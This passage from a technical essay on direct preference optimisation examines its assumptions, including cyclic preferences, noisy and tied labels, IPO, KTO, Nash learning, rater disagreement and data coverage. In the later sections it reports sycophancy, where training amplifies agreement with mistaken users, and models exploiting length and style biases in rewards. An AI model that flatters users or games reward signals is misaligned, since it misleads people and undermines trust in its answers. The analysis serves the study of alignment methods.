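A larger model does not remove this error. It can match the ideal scores more closely, which shrinks the first term of the upper bound towards zero, but it still gives each response one score, and the differences between those scores still sum to zero around every triangle. More data does not help either, because the curl is a property of the preferences themselves. A particular network may also be unable to represent preferences that do fit the one-score assumption, but that is a separate limitation.

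The theorems assume that swapping the order of two responses does not change the preference, although some judges favour whichever response they see first. The theorems also exclude unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

Wills and colleagues relate the loss to contextual preference accuracy, their term for reward accuracy measured over the whole population of pairs and judgments instead of a test set. Reward accuracy is how often the policy has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the reference model. Contextual preference accuracy falls short of its best possible value by at most √(2 × excess loss). In the consistent example, the best scores reach that value because they favour the right response in every pair. In the cycle, any ranking gets at least one pair wrong, so accuracy is at most 58%, compared with 73% for a predictor that treats each pair separately.

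Like any reward accuracy, this measure does not show whether the preferred response is now more probable than the rejected one, or whether both have become less probable. Wills and colleagues state that it does not establish that the quality of generated responses has improved.

### How often real preferences break the model

Most preference datasets cannot be used to answer this question. They usually contain two responses per prompt and one label per pair, so there are no triangles to examine and no percentages for computing log-odds. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses at once, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work.

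Most of the available measurements are of language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases on two public preference datasets, after varying the order of the responses to reduce position bias.

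These rates are hard to interpret, because chance alone produces cycles when a judge's answers vary. A judge who decides each of three pairs by coin flip produces a cycle 25% of the time. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, judging each pair once still produces a cycle about 13% of the time. A rate between 5% and 15% is therefore compatible with the Bradley–Terry model unless the judge gives the same answer every time.

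*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a better test, which allows for sampling noise. It checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model implies this condition but is stricter. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and A beat C 73% of the time each, the preferences would satisfy the condition but not the model. Even so, the language models' choices violated the condition by more than noise could explain in every combination of model and dataset (p < 0.01).

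This is strong evidence that a single score does not explain those models' preferences, which matters for DPO because developers often use language models to label pairs. We cannot infer from it how often human labellers violate the assumption, or by how much.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

A different problem arises when everyone prefers A to B. The log-odds of that preference are then infinite, so minimising DPO's loss requires an infinite gap between the implicit rewards. The optimal policy gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

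Labels usually look unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. In practice, the gap between scores stays finite because a network shares its weights across many pairs and developers stop training early. But then the stopping point keeps the policy near the reference model, and β has less control than the derivation implies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because its reward models are regularised and underfit the labels, which keeps the scores finite. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if both fit the data exactly.

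Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces log-odds with plain probabilities. IPO maximises

(how often the policy's response beats a response drawn from μ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. The reward for a response is now its average win rate against μ. This is never above 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. Write m for the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l). DPO's loss is −log σ(m). Up to a constant factor, IPO's is

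(m − 1/2)²

The target of 1/2 comes from counting each pair twice, once with the chosen response as the winner and a target of 1, and once with the rejected response as the loser and a target of 0. With β at 0.1, the probability of the chosen response should grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, relative to that of the rejected one. Increasing this ratio further raises the loss.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and everyone prefers one of them, DPO's ideal policy always produces the preferred response. IPO's ideal policy produces it 99% of the time when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1, and 51% when β is 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps. DPO converged to the top response at every β they tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

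IPO therefore drops the assumption that preferences are differences between scores on a log-odds scale. It instead assumes the right goal is the average win rate against μ, so the best policy depends on which competing responses were in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence using an exact formula for the policy in terms of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model. An average win rate is still one number per response, so IPO cannot represent cyclic preferences either.

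Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested four responses with partly cyclic preferences. One response beat each of the others 75% of the time. Another beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two. At β = 0.1, training with IPO favoured the first response and training with DPO favoured the second, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99%. That explanation is doubtful because, if every pair is equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their total wins, which puts the first response on top. The DPO result probably came from the sampling or the training run.

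*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, not the individual probabilities.

### Wrong labels

Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters who sometimes answer at random, but DPO's loss does not. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each is then flipped with a fixed probability ε below one half.

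Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, had already suggested a conservative loss, which hedges each label by mixing in its opposite:

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

For a pair with a single label and ε at 0.1, the minimum is at m = 2.2, where the model predicts the labelled choice with 90% probability. This removes the infinite gap, but it also shrinks the preferences that the model learns from correct labels. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second part instead of adding it:

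[ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Let L be the DPO loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. The L′ terms cancel in the average, which leaves (1 − 2ε)L. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L, so the average equals the loss that clean labels would have given.

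The losses pull a pair towards quite different gaps in implicit reward. The table treats one pair on its own, with ε at 0.1:

| Share of labels favouring A over B | DPO | IPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 1.5 | no limit |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 | 2.1 | no limit |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 | 2.2 | no limit |

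Robust DPO corrects for noise by assuming that the true preference is stronger than it appears in the labels, so it worsens the problem of unanimous labels. The weight on each training step equals DPO's weight plus ε / (1 − 2ε), so when ε is 0.1 it never falls below 0.125, however wide the gap becomes.

The method nevertheless did well in tests. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a version of DPO's original film-review experiment with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave robust DPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. When trained on the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Training made fewer than two passes through the data, which may be too few for the unlimited gap to do harm. The paper also reports a test on Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1 and no mention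 of added noise. There, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

Correcting for noise also takes more data. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. This factor is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate and 25 at 40%. The method drops the assumption that every label is drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair and that ε is known. In practice, developers have to tune ε. Errors were equally likely on every pair in the film-review experiment by design, but real labellers probably make more mistakes on close or difficult pairs.

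### Ties

DPO has no way to record that two responses are equally good. Developers often discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older statistical models that give ties their own probability. In the first, by Rao and Kupper, a person notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α:

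P(y_w wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (e²ᵅ − 1) × σ(m − α) × σ(−m − α)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled outcome. Training on a win raises m, while training on a tie moves it towards zero. The researchers set α to log 3 (about 1.1), so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The second model, by Davidson, replaces the win probability with 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ + 2νe^(−m/2)), where ν controls how common ties are.

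In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse and kept the policy closer to the reference model. With either new loss, the same pairs could be added without the drop in performance. However, the researchers identified ties from automatic scores and model outputs, not human judgements. For translation, they took the two outputs, out of 32, with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they used the pair that an earlier DPO model separated least.

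These losses allow comparisons without a winner, but they add the assumption that one threshold, chosen by hand here, suits every prompt and labeller. They still give each response a single score, so they cannot represent cyclic preferences.

### Single labels and KTO

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, with nothing to compare it to. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. It draws on the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. With the default settings, the loss for one response is

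1 − σ(r̂(x, y) − z) if the response is good

1 − σ(z − r̂(x, y)) if it is bad

Here z is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. A good response should end up with a reward above this average, and a bad one with a reward below it. Computing z exactly would require slow sampling, so the training code estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

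KTO needs neither pairs nor the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes instead that a response can be judged good or bad without comparing it to alternatives, and that people's satisfaction follows an S-shaped curve. The first assumption is questionable when the labels come from preference pairs, as they did in most of the experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. They call this naive, because a chosen response may be only the better of two poor ones. KTO's default loss function also leaves out prospect theory's best-known finding, that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that weighting gains at least as heavily as losses usually worked better.

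KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 50.0 when KTO used only one response from each pair.

Most of this gain seems to come from the shape of the curve. Replacing σ with log σ, the shape that DPO uses, lowered the score to 42.5, while removing z lowered it only to 49.5. The S-shape makes training steps vanish for examples the model already gets very right or very wrong. If a "good" response has an extremely low implicit reward, its label may well be a mistake, and KTO ignores the example. But KTO also ignores correct examples that are merely difficult, so Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it can underfit.

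### Dropping scores altogether

None of these losses can represent a cycle. Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference model P(y ≻ y′ | x), a network that reads two responses together and predicts how often people prefer the first. It can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There may then be no best response, so they look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

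π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is how often a response from π beats one from π′. This defines a game between two policies, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if policies can choose responses at random. No opponent beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three responses in a cycle, where each beats the next two thirds of the time. The equilibrium policy produces all three equally often, while a policy that always gives the same response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. If the proportions of raters shift slightly, one response gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, and a policy that maximises reward produces only that response. A small shift the other way makes this policy switch entirely to another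 response, while the equilibrium barely changes. A KL penalty makes the contrast smaller, because tiny differences in reward then hardly move the policy from the reference model.

Nash learning drops the assumption that scores exist. It assumes that the preference model is accurate for any pair of responses the policies might produce, and that it is acceptable to answer the same question differently on different occasions. It also loses much of DPO's simplicity, because it needs a separate preference model and fresh responses from two policies throughout training. In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the second policy, or opponent, is a blend of the current policy and the initial one.

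*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adapts IPO to the same purpose with an online version that draws both responses from the policy being trained. Munos and colleagues note that this version approximates a Nash equilibrium, because the policy itself replaces the fixed competitor μ.

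## The people behind the labels: disagreement, bias and missing information

Each preference label records one person's choice, and someone else might have chosen differently. In the 2023 DPO study by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with each other 65% of the time when comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's best ones. Agreement was 87% when people compared PPO's best summaries with ones it wrote at a high sampling temperature, which won only 17% of the time. Low agreement can therefore mean that the raters were careless or that the responses were about equally good.

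### How often raters agree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two newer datasets with several raters per pair and mostly real user requests. Raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000, even without counting pairs on which every preference was slight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

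Dataset developers often report much higher agreement because they filter the labels first. *HelpSteer2* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.465 for the initial helpfulness ratings, which rose to 0.706 after reviewers checked the ratings and the developers kept only the three closest of up to five per response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 for a set of 40,000 pairs. They recruited more carefully, but they also kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Their figure measures agreement among the labels they kept, so we can't use it to estimate how much people differ.

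Zhang and colleagues read a sample of disputed pairs and found that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, so most of the disagreement isn't carelessness. Length was a factor in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but it suggests that labels would be noisy even if they all came from one person.

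### What DPO learns when people differ

DPO's loss takes no account of who gave a label. Suppose that 70% of raters favour response A by a gap of 1 in their own scores, and 30% favour B by a gap of 3. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the majority chooses A 73% of the time and someone in the minority chooses it 5% of the time. The share of pooled labels that favour A is

0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.53

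But the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. With β at 0.1, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 2.8. A policy that maximised the average score under the same KL penalty would instead multiply the reference model's odds of B over A by about 7.4.

The majority wins because the curve σ flattens as the gap grows. The minority's gap is three times as large, but it moves a person's choices only about twice as far from 50%.

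Calling B the better response assumes that one person's gap of 3 and another's gap of 1 are on the same scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap only means that a person chooses more consistently. Someone might consistently choose one greeting over another without caring much which one they get.

Even if we accept the common scale, no algorithm could recover the average from these labels. If everyone favoured A by a gap of 0.1, the population would also choose A 53% of the time, but its average would favour A. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that comparisons are not enough, in general, to determine even which response has the higher average utility (average value to people). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*,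 extend the result to raters who choose probabilistically, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity or the instructions. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

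Pooled training optimises an old voting rule, the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability, across all voters, of beating the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit rewards do the same, with each competing response weighted by how often it appears in the data. Borda voting gives raters a reason to lie, since they can help a favourite by voting against its strongest rival.

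Hidden context does little harm when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, because the pooled order then usually matches the order of average utilities. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions vary far more about one kind of response than about the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran tests with real labels. In Anthropic's dialogue data, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless, but a model trained on the combined data is not given the question each rater answered. The researchers trained reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The figure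 was 3.7% with harmlessness labels and 25.1% with both.

They then trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13.4% in the best case, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary requests. These figures measure how the reward models rank responses, and the researchers did not train chatbots with those models.

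Ordinary training also captures disagreement between people poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, which use a five-point scale. The model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses in a pair when raters agreed, and 1.34 when raters strongly favoured opposite responses.

### How far average satisfaction can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss from pooling. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user chooses one response over another with probability σ(s × the difference in utility), where s measures how sharply people choose. (They call this number β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β.) Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, so a perfect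 method has a distortion of 1.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

This is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.5 when s is 5, and it approaches s/2 as s grows. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from A and the same tiny utility from each of the others. If the minority is the right size, people split 50:50 on every pair. The labels then don't show which response is A, even though at s = 5 its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other response.

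For large s, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | s/2 | s/2 |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least s, at most of order s² | can grow exponentially with s, or have no bound |

The exponential case arises because one set of scores cannot fit every pair. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and nearly all comparisons involve C. The scores of A and B then mostly reflect how each did against C, and the response that is worse on average can get the higher score. If the reference model almost never produces C, the KL limit forces the policy to choose between A and B using those scores. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the result can be when the compared responses come from the reference model. The unbounded case arises only when the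 two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way.

Distortion may be much lower in real populations than in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. Rating coffees is very different from judging chatbot responses, but I would give measurements like this more weight than the worst-case bounds when judging typical losses.

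### What extra data can fix

The smallest useful addition is a record of which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from one rater to estimate how much people's score gaps vary, then add a correction to DPO's loss. The result is closer to the average utility but still approximate.

If every type of rater labels every pair, training only on the pairs where all the types agree gives an exact solution. This works because the probability that everyone chooses A, divided by the probability that everyone chooses B, is e raised to the sum of their gaps. In the earlier example, seven people have a gap of 1 in favour of A and three have a gap of 3 in favour of B. The sum is −2, so the ten would all choose B about 7.4 times as often as they would all choose A, and B also has the higher average utility. But they would be unanimous on only about one pair in 10,000.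 Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss of this direct kind that finds the right policy must discard every disputed pair.

An experiment on Llama-3-8B compared pooled labels with unanimous ones, using simulated raters who each preferred long, short or medium texts. DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average utility on 67.4% of test pairs with pooled labels and 71.7% with unanimous labels. For an explicit reward model, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. Using DPO instead of a reward model therefore lowered agreement by about 22 points, while pooling the labels lowered it by about 4, although a task that depends only on length may exaggerate this difference.

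A more practical option is to train a reward model for each type of rater, average their scores, relabel the pairs and run DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data but gives up much of DPO's simplicity.

Brodkey and colleagues drop the requirement that everyone get the same policy. Their algorithm requires each user's group memberships, both during training and in use, so that it can give different groups different answers. In the coffee experiment, this cut the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08.

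None of these methods can learn a preference that the candidate responses don't let people express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English responses of 21 models matched only 41% of the respondents' preferences. Training a model with DPO on the usual candidate responses did not teach it the missing values.

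*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers at least publish each rater's labels instead of an average. This takes little effort, and without the individual labels nobody else can try the corrections above.

### Length and flattery

Pooling raters' labels can average out individual tastes, but not a bias that most raters share. The best-known shared bias is a preference for long responses. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models exploiting length and style under both RLHF and DPO, and cites work by Park and colleagues from the same year on the problem and a remedy.

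The labels appear only mildly biased toward longer responses. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model told to prefer longer responses matched 57.1% of human labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, a dataset with demographically balanced raters. Some of that preference is surely justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

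Training can turn a mild preference into a strong one. DPO's ideal policy takes the relative probability of two responses before training and multiplies it by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 57% of the time, the odds are 1.33 to 1. The longer response's probability relative to the shorter one then rises by a factor of about 17 when β is 0.1, but only 1.8 when β is 0.5. Actual training usually stops short of the ideal policy, but it still shifts probability toward the longer response.

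Correcting length bias can cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections, one of which balanced the lengths in the data. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Another worry is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues labelled the features of responses in Anthropic's dialogue data and used a regression to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features.

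Newer measurements suggest a smaller and less consistent effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined that dataset and two others with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreement was appropriate. *ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

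Asking raters for their reasons doesn't establish whether sycophancy or style influenced their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 1.4% of written justifications mentioned sycophantic factors and 5.9% mentioned style. Raters may have followed the instructions to focus on substance, or they may not have noticed what influenced them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a small bias of this kind grows. In the simplest case, it grows when the starting model's agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average than its other responses. Suppose raters choose a response that agrees with a mistaken user 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. If half of the starting model's responses agree with the user, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 agrees 73% of the time. If only 1% of them do, the ideal policy agrees just 2.7% of the time. The same biased labels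 could therefore make one model much more sycophantic and hardly affect another. The paper also notes that most evidence of amplification in real systems is observational, so other causes are hard to rule out.

### Answers that raters cannot check

A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct has to judge it by how correct it looks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect, and that raters who notice an error may differ over how much it matters. When a rater prefers a wrong answer because it is more convincing, DPO lowers the probability of the correct one.

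Quality control based on agreement can make this worse. If one rater in five spots a subtle error, keeping the three closest labels may discard the only correct one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can also push many raters in the same direction, which leaves their agreement high. Robust DPO does not help either, because these mistakes are not random.

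The obvious remedy is to use better-qualified raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming questions. They encouraged raters to search the web but banned them from using language models.

That ban may have been a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling pairs against a human-verified set. On uncontroversial pairs, people without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, and a language model alone did so 75% of the time. A combination of the two reached 93% when the model could also consult similar pairs that people had already labelled. The same project produced the verified labels, which may favour its combined method.

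### Labels from AI models

Many developers skip human raters. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets. Wang and colleagues point out that such a dataset cannot be more accurate than its labeller, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

AI labels are more consistent than human ones. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and models ranged from about 80% to 90%. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their labels are right.

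They can also miss what a particular user wants. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people compare pairs of answers to their own past questions, where only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Under ordinary instructions, people had no clear preference (39% to 42%, with the rest ties). A language model judge chose the personalised answer much more often and predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, even though it could see the same personal information.

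AI labels can also hide disagreement. If people split 53% to 47% on a pair of responses, a single model may still give the same verdict every time, and DPO's loss then treats the preference as unanimous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that different language models disagree most on the texts that divide people. This suggests that several models could help to flag disputed pairs, although the task was classifying texts, not comparing responses.

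### What a separate reward model changes

RLHF shares nearly all of these problems, because its reward model learns from the same labels with the same loss.

A developer can correct a reward model before the policy learns from it. They can train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and decide how to combine them, or subtract a penalty for length. With DPO, they have to make the same changes in the labels or the loss. Shirali and colleagues prove that an exact method must discard disputed pairs, but the proof applies only to direct losses, so averaging separate reward models avoids this requirement.

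DPO's implicit reward also depends directly on response length, because it is a sum over tokens. At β = 0.1, making every token 1% more likely adds about 0.2 points to the reward of a 200-token response and 0.4 to that of a 400-token one. A separate reward model can learn to favour longer responses, but its formula doesn't tie the score to the number of tokens.

### Whether choices show what people value

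Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people's choices would be the wrong target even if a developer could solve all these problems and predict every choice perfectly, because preferences leave out much of the content of human values. A rater might choose a refusal because the request was dangerous or because the other response rambled. Only the first reason should affect how the model handles other dangerous requests, but DPO receives the same label in both cases.

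They also argue that some values may have no common scale. Someone torn between a kind answer and a frank one may have no fixed rate at which to trade kindness for frankness. The rater must choose anyway, and the Bradley–Terry model turns that choice into a difference between two numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) agrees that comparisons lose essential information, and concludes that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy.

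A rater's choice can be evidence of which response better meets a standard, even if it doesn't define that standard. Developers can first agree on what a good response is and then ask raters which of two responses comes closer. About 90% of the justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* mentioned factors close to the qualities in the guidelines, which suggests that raters respond to such guidance. People have to apply any written standard to particular cases, and comparisons are an easy way to record their judgments. Shirali and colleagues similarly regard the trained policy as a practical tool and not as a representation of users' collective interests.

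I think this reply successfully defends DPO as a way of teaching a standard, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the trained model reflects what people value. The reply is also more convincing for narrow standards than for broad ones. Raters with the knowledge to check can apply "contains no factual errors" in much the same way, but "more helpful" requires each of them to decide what helpfulness means, so their personal preferences affect the labels again.

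## Where the responses come from: fixed data, the model's own samples and reinforcement learning

The responses in a preference pair are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. Most DPO users rely on existing datasets, which are off-policy. Even the model's own responses become less on-policy as training changes the model.

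The origin of the responses matters because DPO learns only from those in its dataset. Suppose a model often pads its answers with apologies, but no response in the dataset contains one, so no pair directly penalises the habit. PPO would sample some apologetic answers during training, and the reward model would score them, though perhaps incorrectly.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the case where the reference model wrote the responses. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

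π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy, prompt and response. Since a policy could put all its probability on any one response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Language models meet this condition on paper, but C is enormous. A single 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 already requires a C of about 10⁶⁰.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use three responses to show what can go wrong without coverage. In a slightly softened version of their example, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and C a probability of 0.01. β is 1, 73% of raters prefer A to B, and nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's loss is lowest when A is 2.72 times as likely as B, which leaves room for very different policies:

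| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely produces C | 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.010 | 0.582 | 0.11 |
| Mostly produces C | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 3.83 |

Both policies fit the labels perfectly. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that DPO's loss stays the same if we multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way.

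The RLHF objective does distinguish between the two policies, because it averages the KL penalty over the policy's own responses. For its optimal policy to produce C 90% of the time, the reward model would have to score C 6.4 points above A, as if 99.8% of people preferred C to A. DPO and RLHF therefore share an optimum, but DPO can have many others when the data leave out some responses.

In Xu and colleagues' example, preferences are unanimous and the reference model never produces response C. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can still fail when the true rewards are bounded and the implicit reward is nearly exact on the data. They also show that, with global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order √ε times a coverage constant, where ε is the implicit reward's mean squared error on the data. RLHF has a similar bound, but its constant only has to hold for policies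 near the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With scores between −5 and 5 and β at 0.1, the KL limit is 100, whereas the summarisers in Song and colleagues' experiments ended between 27 and 69. The theorem gives a reason to expect RLHF to do better on patchy data, but it doesn't estimate how much better. Raheja and Pochhi summarise it as requiring coverage of the optimal policy alone, but Song and colleagues assume more than that and conjecture that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough for RLHF.

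In a real network, training on one response also changes the probability of others, because the same weights produce them all. Kim and colleagues took a single gradient step on one pair and found that a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. This can be useful, since a model trained on labels that favour a moderately clear answer over a confusing one may learn to produce a very clear answer that is not in the data. It can also make wrong answers more likely. In a test by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one wrong response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response appeared in none of the comparisons.

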